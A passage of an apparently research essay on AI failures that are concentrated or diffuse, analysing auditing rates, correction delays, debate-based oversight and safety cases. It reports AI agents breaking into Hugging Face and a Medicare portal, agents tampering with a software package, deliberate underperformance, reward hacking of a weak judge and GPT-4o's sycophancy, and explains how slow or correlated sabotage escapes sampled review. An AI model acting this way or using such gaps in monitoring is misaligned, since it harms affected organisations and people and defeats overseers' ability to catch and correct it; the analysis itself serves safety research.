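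The place of these conversations in the table depends on who reviews them. Users tend to approve of them, while an AI rater with explicit criteria identifies them. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A careful person reading conversations at random would need about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing a severe case of an AI confirming a delusion or inventing information.

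These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had actually formed distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people may never return to the chat to report it. Whether each bad action here is mild is also debatable, because L and ρ depend on whose losses they measure. A conversation that confirms a persecution delusion can be low-stakes for a company that handles millions of conversations but high-stakes for the user, for whom it could be a disaster.

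### When repetition would not reveal the harm

Greenblatt and Roger admitted that the break-in is awkward to classify. It takes only a few steps, so it looks like a high-stakes failure. But lowering the stakes would not have solved the problem. Even if the break-in had to happen 1,000 times before it did unacceptable harm, reviewers who checked 2% of the steps would see steps from about 20 or more break-ins and approve them all.

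They considered calling such a failure low-stakes, because it would survive in a low-stakes world. They left the question open because it isn't clear what it means to lower the stakes of a particular act. One could divide the break-in into 1,000 smaller acts, each doing a thousandth of the damage, such as copying one unimportant file. But these would be different acts, and reviewers who approved the original might recognise some of them. One could also keep the break-in the same and imagine a company large enough to survive 1,000 of them. Stolen files would then turn up elsewhere, and people might learn from the consequences what they could not learn from the steps.

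The break-in is easier to classify as an auditing failure, meaning that reviewers checked the steps and missed the problem. They may have had too few chances to catch it, or they may have been unable to recognise any of the steps as bad. Suppose reviewers check every step and have a 5% chance of recognising each bad one. They would have only a 19% chance of catching a four-step break-in, but would almost certainly catch one that took 200 steps. Better reviewers would help in the four-step case, and so would forcing the system to take more steps. If reviewers had no chance of recognising any step, more steps would make no difference.

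### When feedback comes only a few times

Greenblatt and Roger also criticize Christiano's definition for having no time limit. His target lets T grow without limit, so the average gap between the system and an aligned one eventually becomes as small as anyone likes. Real companies have a limited number of years and may get useful feedback only a few times.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 pension plans a year, and its company can judge a plan only by its results a year later. The correction delay k is then 1,000 plans. If ρ = 1 and L = 20,000, Z/k is 20, so the company has 20 rounds of correction before the loss could become unacceptable. It gets only five of those rounds in its first five years, even though a ratio of 20 looks low-stakes.

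The sharper guarantee from online learning, √(kT), shows how much this matters. With ρ = 1, it allows an average gap per decision of √(kT)/T, or √(k/T). Since T/k is the number of rounds of feedback so far, the gap is one divided by the square root of that number:

| Rounds of feedback | Average gap per decision, as a share of ρ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,750 | 2.4% |

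A system that developers retrain every five hours goes through about 1,750 rounds in a year, while the pension system would take 1,750 years to go through as many. The convexity caveat applies here too, so the percentages are only illustrative.

Labour-intensive reviews cause the same problem. If a large team needs six weeks to investigate a system's work properly, it can finish about eight investigations a year. The number of reviews also matters when each is very unlikely to catch a bad action. Reviewers who recognise one in 1,000 of the bad actions they check will eventually notice one, but they have only about a 10% chance of doing so in the first 100 checks. If the company shuts down or replaces the system by then, it will probably never learn that the system acted badly.

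### A thousand small pieces

People who worry about AI often have abrupt, irreversible acts in mind, and Christiano asked whether his low-stakes assumption dismissed their concerns. He answered by imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change, such as to a country's infrastructure or its government, is slow and difficult and has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No AI system could take over such a world all at once, and every decision in it would be low-stakes. He argued that things could still go very badly, deteriorating "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

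The safeguards in this world slow every change down, which gives people time to object, but that time only helps if someone can tell that a change is harmful. If a committee approves small changes it doesn't understand, ten years of weekly meetings offer about as much protection as a single meeting.

Buhl and colleagues give a version of Christiano's formula that shows this. Where he aimed for a total gap within O(ρk√T), they allow for

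O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

where ε′ is the share of decisions that are still mistakes after training, because training itself is imperfect. The new term grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, both terms come to 10,000 units after a million decisions, and from then on the new one is larger. Its contribution to the average gap never shrinks.

The earlier single system with L = 1,000 clearly met the low-stakes condition, and it can lose at most 10 units between corrections. But if 1% of its decisions are mistakes that each lose one unit, and no correction ever removes them, the loss reaches 1,000 units after 100,000 decisions. The low-stakes condition limits the damage before the first correction, but not damage that corrections fail to stop.

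That loss might still be worth accepting. If the savings assistant earns each client $50 and its slant costs them $1, they are better off with it. But people can't weigh a loss against a gain when they don't know the loss exists.

Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people are less likely to miss a mistake the more severe it is, which would leave only trivial mistakes uncorrected. They offer no evidence for this, and it doesn't fully answer Christiano's concern about failures made up of parts that are each trivial. They also acknowledge that their research agent might sabotage work slowly, through statements that are misleading but not false. Their main protection is to reset the agent's isolated data centre after each task, so that the agent can't easily coordinate small errors across tasks.

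Low-stakes work can still be important. The research Buhl and colleagues have in mind includes making later, more powerful systems safe. They argue that an early, very capable system could do this research under low-stakes conditions if its developers were careful enough. Each answer might be minor even though the research as a whole determined whether a much more dangerous system was safe to use.

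Christiano expected this kind of gradual harm if alignment failed and people did little to resist. He told Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, that by default he pictured a world that would "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less of what was going on. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees no results, and can't find out whom to hold responsible. If people did resist strongly, he thought violent conflict was more likely.

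He also gave two reasons people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems. They might have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently, and they might not be sure whether things were going well or badly. Either would delay correction, so k would rise towards Z even if no decision became more harmful.

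## Failures that are neither clearly concentrated nor clearly diffuse

An agent that erases the only copy of a recording is clearly a concentrated failure, and a year of slightly slanted savings advice is a diffuse one. Many failures have features of both. For example, hundreds of systems may act badly within a few days, or one bad action may take months to cause harm. Other failures are hard to classify because no single action is bad, or because many mild errors are all biased in the same direction.

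### Bursts

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt was one of the three investigators. The counts are approximate because some activity was missing from the records and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

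According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion took place on 11–13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

The failure looks diffuse because 700 agents took part. If reviewers had examined a random 2% of the agents, they would have expected to see 14 of the 700, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing none. But its timing makes it look concentrated, since it was over before OpenAI knew about it. Greenblatt and Roger would call it a latency failure.

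That label implies that reviewers had no real chance to step in, but here they had several. The messages began three days before the intrusion. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. A 2% sample would have contained about 20, which one person could have read in an afternoon at ten minutes each. Even a two-day review would have finished before 11 July.

A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to unusual network activity during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident therefore began as an auditing failure, because people looked at a warning and underrated it, and later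 became a latency failure.

It is also unclear how many bad actions the intrusion needed. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. But OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of events at Hugging Face to a single agent. If that agent could have carried out the intrusion without help, then Z, the number of bad actions needed, was much smaller than one would guess from the number of agents. A 2% sample of agents would have had only a 2% chance of including that agent, and the other 699 agents would have made the failure easier to notice.

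Whether three days is a short time depends on the company. A company that retrains its system every five hours can make about 14 corrections in three days, while a team that needs six weeks for an investigation would be 7% of the way through one.

### Few actions with slow consequences

Some bad actions cause no harm at first. An agent that prepares training data for a new medical model might mislabel one batch, marking adult doses as suitable for small children. Developers train the model on that batch two months later, and hospitals start using the model three months after that. The mislabeling is a single action that an audit of 2% of actions would probably miss, and the consequences could be grave. But people have five months to find the mistake by inspecting the data, testing the model or trying it in one hospital first.

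Reviewers who sample each day's actions either pick this action on the day it happens or miss it. The remaining months help only if someone later checks the data or model it produced. The failure is therefore concentrated for people who review actions and much less so for people who review the resulting data or model. Once hospitals use the model, the one bad action has led to thousands of bad answers. A random sample would soon pick these up, but a single wrong dose could already have killed a child.

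Insecure code that rarely runs works in a similar way. An agent might write the software that a bank uses to restore its accounts after a crash, and leave out a security check. The flaw does no harm until the bank has a crash, so the question is whether someone finds it first. If finding the flaw would take F years on average, the first crash U years on average, and both come at random, the chance that someone finds the flaw in time is

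U/(F + U)

| Average time to find the flaw (F) | Average time until the code runs (U) | Chance of finding it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 91% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 50% |
| 20 years | 5 years | 20% |
| 6 months | 1 day | 0.5% |

A flaw that is almost certain to do damage in code that runs daily can be almost harmless in code that runs every few years, even with the same reviewers. The formula is only a rough guide, because banks inspect code on a schedule and may test the restoring software just before they need it.

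OpenAI describes a real case from the same July. Beginning on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software package in the company's internal store with an altered one. Any test that loaded the package afterwards would have run the altered version. OpenAI began cleaning up its systems on 20 July and found no evidence that any test had loaded the altered version. The bad action had been complete for eleven days, apparently without consequences.

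A late discovery can also end well by luck. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back over billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

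The bad action was confirmed 88 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, so at least a third of the correction delay had nothing to do with review. At a hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

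The harm was limited because of what the portal contained. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no medical histories or bank details. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If the files had held the medical histories of Australia's 27 million people, the damage might have been done in June, and finding out in August would have been too late. The agent's actions could have been the same in both cases, so a classification based only on the number and speed of actions would treat the two cases alike.

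OpenAI could find the incident only because it had kept records. Reviewers who know what to look for can examine nearly every past action, even if they sampled only a few at the time. By October 2026, OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told over 100 organisations about incidents. Such a search is most useful when the harm is slow. It could find the altered software package before anyone ran it, but it could not restore the museum's recording.

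### Actions that are harmful only together

Suppose two agents write software for a children's hospital. One writes a module that records each child's weight in pounds, as instructed. The other writes a module that reads the number as kilograms and calculates the dose. A child who weighs 44 pounds, about 20 kilograms, then gets the dose for a 44-kilogram child, which is 2.2 times the correct amount. Each module is sound by itself, just as two pieces of code can each be safe alone but open a security hole together.

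Reviewers could check the modules in pairs, but a thousand modules make 499,500 pairs, and at ten minutes a pair, checking them all would take one person about 47 years. The harm might also need three modules, in which case checking pairs could miss it. Running the whole program on one imaginary child would reveal the mistake in minutes, so the problem is easy to recognise with the right test. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine security weaknesses into attacks that may not be apparent to people who assess each weakness separately.

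A catastrophe that needs 100 preconditions is harder to classify. An agent that manages a chemical plant might make 100 changes in a year, each for a sensible reason. It might postpone an inspection, raise an alarm threshold or move a night shift, for example. None of these changes does any harm until the last precondition is in place and the plant explodes.

Under Christiano's definition, the value after each action is calculated as if the system behaves as an aligned one from then on. After 99 of the changes, an aligned system would not make the hundredth, so the first 99 destroy no value and the hundredth destroys all of it. By this measure the situation is high-stakes and a single action does all the damage, even though the failure took 100 actions over a year.

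This is a little too simple, because the missing preconditions may also come about by accident. Suppose each of them has an even chance of doing so, and the explosion would cost 1,000 units. The cost of a change is then the amount by which it raises the expected damage:

| Change | Chance of an explosion afterwards | Cost of this change |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 95th | 3% | 16 |
| 98th | 25% | 125 |
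| 99th | 50% | 250 |
| 100th | 100% | 500 |

The first 90 changes together add less than one unit of loss, and the last ten add 999. A reviewer has to know how many preconditions are already in place to work out any of these figures. A reviewer who sees only the change itself would score a postponed inspection the same whether it was the 5th change or the 100th. Z doesn't help either, because Buhl and colleagues count only actions that are individually bad.

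Reviewers could count each precondition as a harm of 10 units, a hundredth of the explosion's damage. The explosion would then be an ordinary diffuse failure that takes 100 bad actions, and reviewers who check 2% of actions would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them by the halfway point.

The proposal has serious weaknesses. Whoever writes the list of preconditions has to foresee the explosion. The changes on the list also have ordinary uses. If the agent makes 10,000 harmless changes a year at other plants and 5% of them match the list, a penalty of 10 units each would total 5,000 units for a year of good work, five times the harm of the explosion. Training on that score would teach the agent never to postpone an inspection, even when the inspector is ill. The flat penalty is also 20 times too high for the 90th change and 50 times too low for the 100th.

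But preconditions, unlike most actions, last. An alarm with the wrong threshold stays that way until someone resets it. People can therefore inspect the plant instead of the agent's actions, and checking a list of 100 items once a week is much less work than sampling thousands of changes. If the number of preconditions in place rises from 40 to 60, people can see this while there is still time to act. This seems the best version of the proposal, though it still needs the list and works only for preconditions that people can see.

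### Many small errors that agree

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each buy the next day's electricity for one town, and each copy buys one megawatt too much or too little. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the country's total purchase is typically off by about √1,000, or 32 megawatts. If every copy errs in the same direction, the total is off by 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, even though each copy's mistake is no larger than before.

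Real errors usually fall somewhere in between. If c is the correlation between any two copies' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, the typical total error of n copies is

√(n(1 + (n − 1)c))

| Correlation (c) | Typical total error of 1,000 copies, in megawatts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 707 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

Even a weak correlation between the copies' errors makes their average error much more uncertain. With a correlation of 0.1, the average error of 1,000 copies is about as uncertain as that of ten independent copies. If the country keeps 500 megawatts in reserve, it can usually cope with a correlation of 0.1 but not with one of 0.5.

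Errors cancel only when their gains and losses are pooled. A client who loses a dollar through bad savings advice gets nothing back when another client gains one. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out either, no matter how independent the remaining errors are.

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often models make the same mistake, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. In one collection of results, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. In another, they agreed 60% of the time. Two models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more, which suggests that shared mistakes will not disappear as models improve.

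*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If each model had failed independently on a fifth of the questions, the majority would have been wrong on only about 0.4% of all questions.

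*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement rates like these depend on how many answers there are to choose from and how tempting the wrong ones are. Two unrelated models may therefore choose the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for some of this by comparing models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a baseline that reflected each model's usual wrong answers. It still found signs of shared errors, and the models were often confident in them. But the test had only 46 questions, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

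All these studies compared different models. Copies of one model share the same training, so they presumably agree more than different models do, although the same model can answer a question differently when asked twice. Multiple-choice tests can't show how errors would add up in a task such as buying electricity. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that errors are independent, but it doesn't give a value of c for any real system.

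Shared errors also weaken review when the reviewer is another AI model. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both are wrong on 10%, and the reviewer catches none of the first model's errors.

A fault shared by all 1,000 copies is easier to deal with than 1,000 different faults, because reviewers only have to find it once and one round of retraining can correct every copy. This helps little when all the copies act on the same morning, because the correction comes too late to prevent the power cut.

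Christiano's formula gives the same result whether the copies count as many systems or as one. A thousand copies that each make one decision before retraining, with at most one unit at stake in each decision, have ρ = 1 and k = 1,000. A single system that buys all the electricity in one decision has ρ = 1,000 and k = 1. In both cases, the most damage possible before retraining, ρk, is 1,000 units. The copies' chance of doing that much damage depends on how correlated their failures are, which the formula leaves out.

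### One spectrum or several properties

Since these cases fall between the two labels, one might place them on a spectrum from concentrated to diffuse. The difficulty is deciding what the spectrum measures:

| Case | Bad actions | Time to step in before the harm | What reviewers would have to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Those of about 700 agents, though fewer might have been enough | About three days after the first messages | The agents' messages |
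| Medicare files | Those of one agent | Almost none | The records of the agent's run |
| Mislabelled training data | One | Five months | The data or the new model |
| Pounds and kilograms | Two | Until the first dose | Both modules together |
| Chemical plant | 100 | Up to a year | The number of preconditions in place |
| Electricity orders | 1,000 | Less than a day | The total of all the orders |

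If we sort the cases by the number of bad actions, the training data is at the concentrated end and the electricity orders are at the diffuse end. If we sort them by the time available, the order reverses. A single line can't show both orders, and placing a case "in the middle" has no clear meaning.

Neither label describes these cases as well as the number of bad actions, their pace and how easily reviewers recognise them, though these measures need some adjustment. For the training data, pace has to mean the time between the action and the harm. For the hospital software, how easily reviewers recognise bad actions depends on which pieces of work they look at together. For the electricity orders, a count of 1,000 is misleading without some idea of how closely the errors agree.

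Greenblatt's point that concentration is a matter of degree fits a single company with a fixed way of reviewing, because the company could rank its risks on a spectrum by its chance of noticing each failure in time. But the same chance can have different causes. With a 2% sample, reviewers have a 33% chance of noticing a failure that takes 20 bad actions if they recognise every one they see, and the same chance of noticing one that takes 1,000 if they recognise only 2% of those they see. If the reviewers learned to recognise every bad action they see, the chance would rise to almost 100% for the failure with 1,000 bad actions and stay at 33% for the one with 20.

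## Why diffuse failures call for better feedback and continued training

When a failure takes 1,000 bad actions, a company has time to judge some of them after the fact and retrain its system before the harm becomes unacceptable. Researchers therefore propose addressing diffuse failures by improving how a system's actions are judged and continuing to train it on those judgements. Neither is much use alone, because retraining removes only the faults found by judging the system's actions.

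Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 10% of them are bad. The bad decisions fall into five equally common kinds, and reviewers recognise four of the five. The company retrains the system every night on the reviewers' verdicts, and each round halves the mistakes they recognise:

| Rounds of retraining | Recognised mistakes | Unrecognised mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 10% |
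| 1 | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2% | 2.25% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% |

Over 100 days the system makes about 21,600 bad decisions, compared with 100,000 if the company never retrained it. Retraining twice a day would prevent only about 800 of these, while teaching the reviewers to recognise half of the mistakes they now miss would prevent about 9,800. Once a company retrains regularly, further improvement is limited by how well it can judge the system's decisions.

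### A safety case for a research agent

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, have worked out what this approach would require for one system. Their safety case sketch concerns a language model that is somewhat better than people at AI research and that an AI company uses only internally.

The company runs two copies. One advises developers in conversation and cannot run code. The other is an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as which design would suit a new piece of software, and it works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They ask only technical questions and avoid value judgements, because Buhl and colleagues expect people to have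 less systematic bias on technical matters. The main argument covers the agent. The adviser would need a separate argument that deals with risks such as misleading advice.

Developers would struggle to judge such papers unaided, since the agent knows more than they do. Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent through debate, a method of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who is right, and the winner receives the higher reward. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

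Following every argument and every possible reply to it would be far too much work. In practice, a debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge rules only on the small question at its end. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about who is better, although it explores a tiny share of the possible moves. In the version they have in mind, one system, the prover, breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. An AI model that imitates human judges gives the verdicts.

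The debates continue while the agent is at work. They cover every answer and action, asking questions such as whether a step is the right next one, and developers retrain the agent after every k steps. Because the debates check everything rather than a random sample, p is 100% in the earlier formula 1 − (1 − pd)^n, and the company can miss bad actions only if d, the chance of recognising one, is below 100%.

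Developers check the final paper more strictly. They train another version of the model to assess it, hold several debates about it and use the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate passes a false paper 20% of the time and the mistakes are independent, only 0.03% of false papers pass five debates. But if the judge consistently misses a certain kind of error, a paper with that error may pass all five. The check also rejects some sound papers. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time, the company loses 23% of its sound papers.

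### Counting bad actions in a run

The argument that this agent is safe has four parts. Training must have made the agent good at debate, so that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy. An agent that good at debate must be mostly correct, making mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases. Continued training must keep that share below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use. The company must also show that an agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

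The last part depends on low stakes. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a run, ε is 1%, and it takes at least 20 bad actions to sabotage the research (Z = 20), for example by faking data or adding errors to the code. The agent then takes five bad actions per run on average, well short of 20. Buhl and colleagues assume that each bad action is as harmful as an action in this setting can be. They consider this cautious because nobody knows where the judgement fails or what the remaining mistakes would do.

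An average of five does not rule out an unlucky run, so the chance of reaching 20 matters as well. If mistakes are independent, it depends very strongly on the error rate:

| Error rate (ε) | Average bad actions in a run | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | less than one in a million |
| 2% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 15 | 12% |
| 4% | 20 | 53% |

A company that believes ε is 1% when it is really 3% would therefore be badly wrong about its safety. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε instead of a single figure, to show how uncertain the estimate is.

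A deeper problem with the calculation is that an error rate limits how many mistakes there are but doesn't guarantee that they are unrelated to one another. The Institute's research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, points out that learning theory normally treats the remaining mistakes as random, while the worst case for safety is a very capable system that controls where they occur.

The reset between runs keeps bad actions from adding up, so the limit of 20 is meant to apply to each run separately. If they did add up, an agent that takes five bad actions in each run would reach 20 after four runs, or two days at 12 hours each. For 100 linked runs to average fewer than 20 bad actions in total, ε would have to be below 0.04%.

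This works only if the runs are separate. The papers leave the data centre, and developers build later work on them. Runs of the same model may also share a mistaken belief, so several papers could be wrong in the same direction even if the runs never communicate. As a further safeguard against slow sabotage, Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious correlations between papers. This seems sensible, but a correlation between correct papers would be harmless, and developers may not know which kind they have found.

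### Mistakes that training never removes

The extended formula from earlier, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), describes the same limit as the opening example. The loss per decision from learning late, ρk/√T, shrinks with use, while the loss per decision from mistakes that the training signal does not capture stays at ρε′.

With the same values as before (ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%), and ignoring the constant that the O hides, the average loss per decision is:

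| Decisions (T) | From learning late | From unseen mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The allowed losses from correction delay and from unseen mistakes are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which here is a million decisions. Before that point, retraining faster helps more, and after it, judging better does. At 100 million decisions, the allowed total loss is 1.1 million units. Halving the correction delay lowers it to 1.05 million, while halving the share of unseen mistakes lowers it to 600,000. Under the sharper guarantee from the theory of delayed feedback, √(kT), the two losses are equal earlier, at k/ε′², or 100,000 decisions.

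Buhl and colleagues give the extended formula in a footnote as a form their claim could take, without proving it. The formula also treats ε′ as fixed. If continued training on a flawed signal makes the agent's mistakes more common, the loss will grow faster than use does. An experiment at Google DeepMind, described below, suggests that this can happen.

### What the argument takes for granted

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case for a real system this way with the techniques available in 2025. They present the sketch as a list of what remains to be done. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists it among work on alignment safety cases, none of which had been formally peer reviewed.

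One assumption is that the agent does not deliberately underperform during training. Training can reinforce only what a system tries, so an agent that held back its best arguments would never be rewarded for them, and a good training record would prove little. Buhl and colleagues want evidence, which they call an exploration guarantee, that the agent is not passing up substantial rewards, but they do not yet know how to obtain it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) used models built for the purpose to show that such underperformance is possible, and found that simple forms of it are detectable.

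Another assumption concerns obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater could locate with any realistic amount of computing. The opponent may know that such an argument is wrong and still be unable to show why. Buhl and colleagues hope that the version with a prover and an estimator will give debaters no advantage from using these arguments. But this version requires stability, which means that small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the answer. For example, a conclusion that rests on 20 independent steps is 82% certain if each step is 99% certain, but only 44% certain if each step is 96% certain, and a judge who goes by what is more likely would then reject it. When stability fails, the method gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

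Buhl and colleagues expect the assumption that judges are reliable to be among the hardest to secure. Random mistakes do little damage because they cancel out over many debates. Even if judges choose the right side only 58% of the time, training still favours the truth on average, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to the question. Judges who are right 95% of the time but always wrong about one kind of claim are more dangerous, since every debate about such a claim trains the agent to give a false answer.

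*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people as judges in five experiments on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew much about. In one experiment, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI model argued for one of the answers. The accuracy of groups that decided by weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

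These results are encouraging, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong, and the results do not show whether the remaining errors are random. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues looked for a systematic error in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They asked 369 people to each read one AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a style, such as needless length or technical jargon, meant to exploit a known bias. On average this moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The true figure is probably between 2.9 and 14.2 points, and the study was too small to show an effect for any single style.

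The order of the speakers mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time, worse than chance, when it spoke second. Developers can easily deal with this systematic error by swapping the order, but a bias that nobody has thought of is harder to balance out.

Liu and colleagues probably overstate how often style would win debates in practice, because they told the debaters to use these styles and kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. Detective stories also differ greatly from AI research, and judges of technical questions may have more to check but less idea of what to check. Directing judges towards evidence might help, since people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. But more careful readers may simply be more likely to mention evidence,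 so the comparison doesn't prove that this would work.

The sketch relies on an AI model that imitates human judges, but AI judges do not respond to debate as people do. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges modelled on particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, while the people themselves were right 70.1% of the time. Higher accuracy is welcome, but the models did not judge as those people did.

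People may also trust the AI too much. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this risk probably grows when evaluators believe that the system knows more than they do, which is the situation debate is meant to handle.

### Training on a weak judge

The studies of judges measure single verdicts. Training uses a judge's verdicts thousands of times, and a system can learn to win approval in ways unrelated to being right, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate reduces it. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation.

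In the simpler arrangement, the judge read each solution and scored it. The model's scores kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. The judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A company that had no answer key and looked only at the scores would have thought everything was going well.

With debate, a second player criticised each solution before the judge scored it. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy of 74.7% instead of losing it. The best accuracy without the critic was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this small gain less important than the fact that the accuracy lasted.

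In the simpler arrangement, the extended formula's ε′ was not fixed. Mistakes became more common as training went on, so more training on the same poor signal made things worse. Continued training therefore helps with diffuse failures only while the signal is good enough. Someone has to keep checking the signal, and most important work has no answer key to check it against.

Debate also needed a limit on the critic's length. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing more, which misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but may also have prevented useful explanations. They think a system trained with debate would exploit its judge unless developers add such limits. They tested only mathematics and judged only the final answer, which is either right or wrong, whereas research papers are harder to judge.

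Debate may also need an able critic. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. That paper cites a study of four games, where debate did best among the methods compared, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. Feedback therefore has to keep improving as the systems do.

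In a discussion of the research agenda, a member of the Institute's team also proposed assuming that people are wrong about some small share of questions, without knowing which ones. The method would then check whether errors on that share could reverse the answer and, if so, report that the answer is uncertain. An answer that depends on a single human judgment would fail this check, while one with many independent grounds would pass. The method would answer fewer questions, but it would report uncertainty in some cases where a mistake would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

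### The flattering GPT-4o update

Ordinary feedback failed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The failure was diffuse because no single compliment does much harm and the model gave them to an enormous number of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

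OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old model is useful because it is quick and works without a good training signal, as long as people notice the problem and the old version was better.

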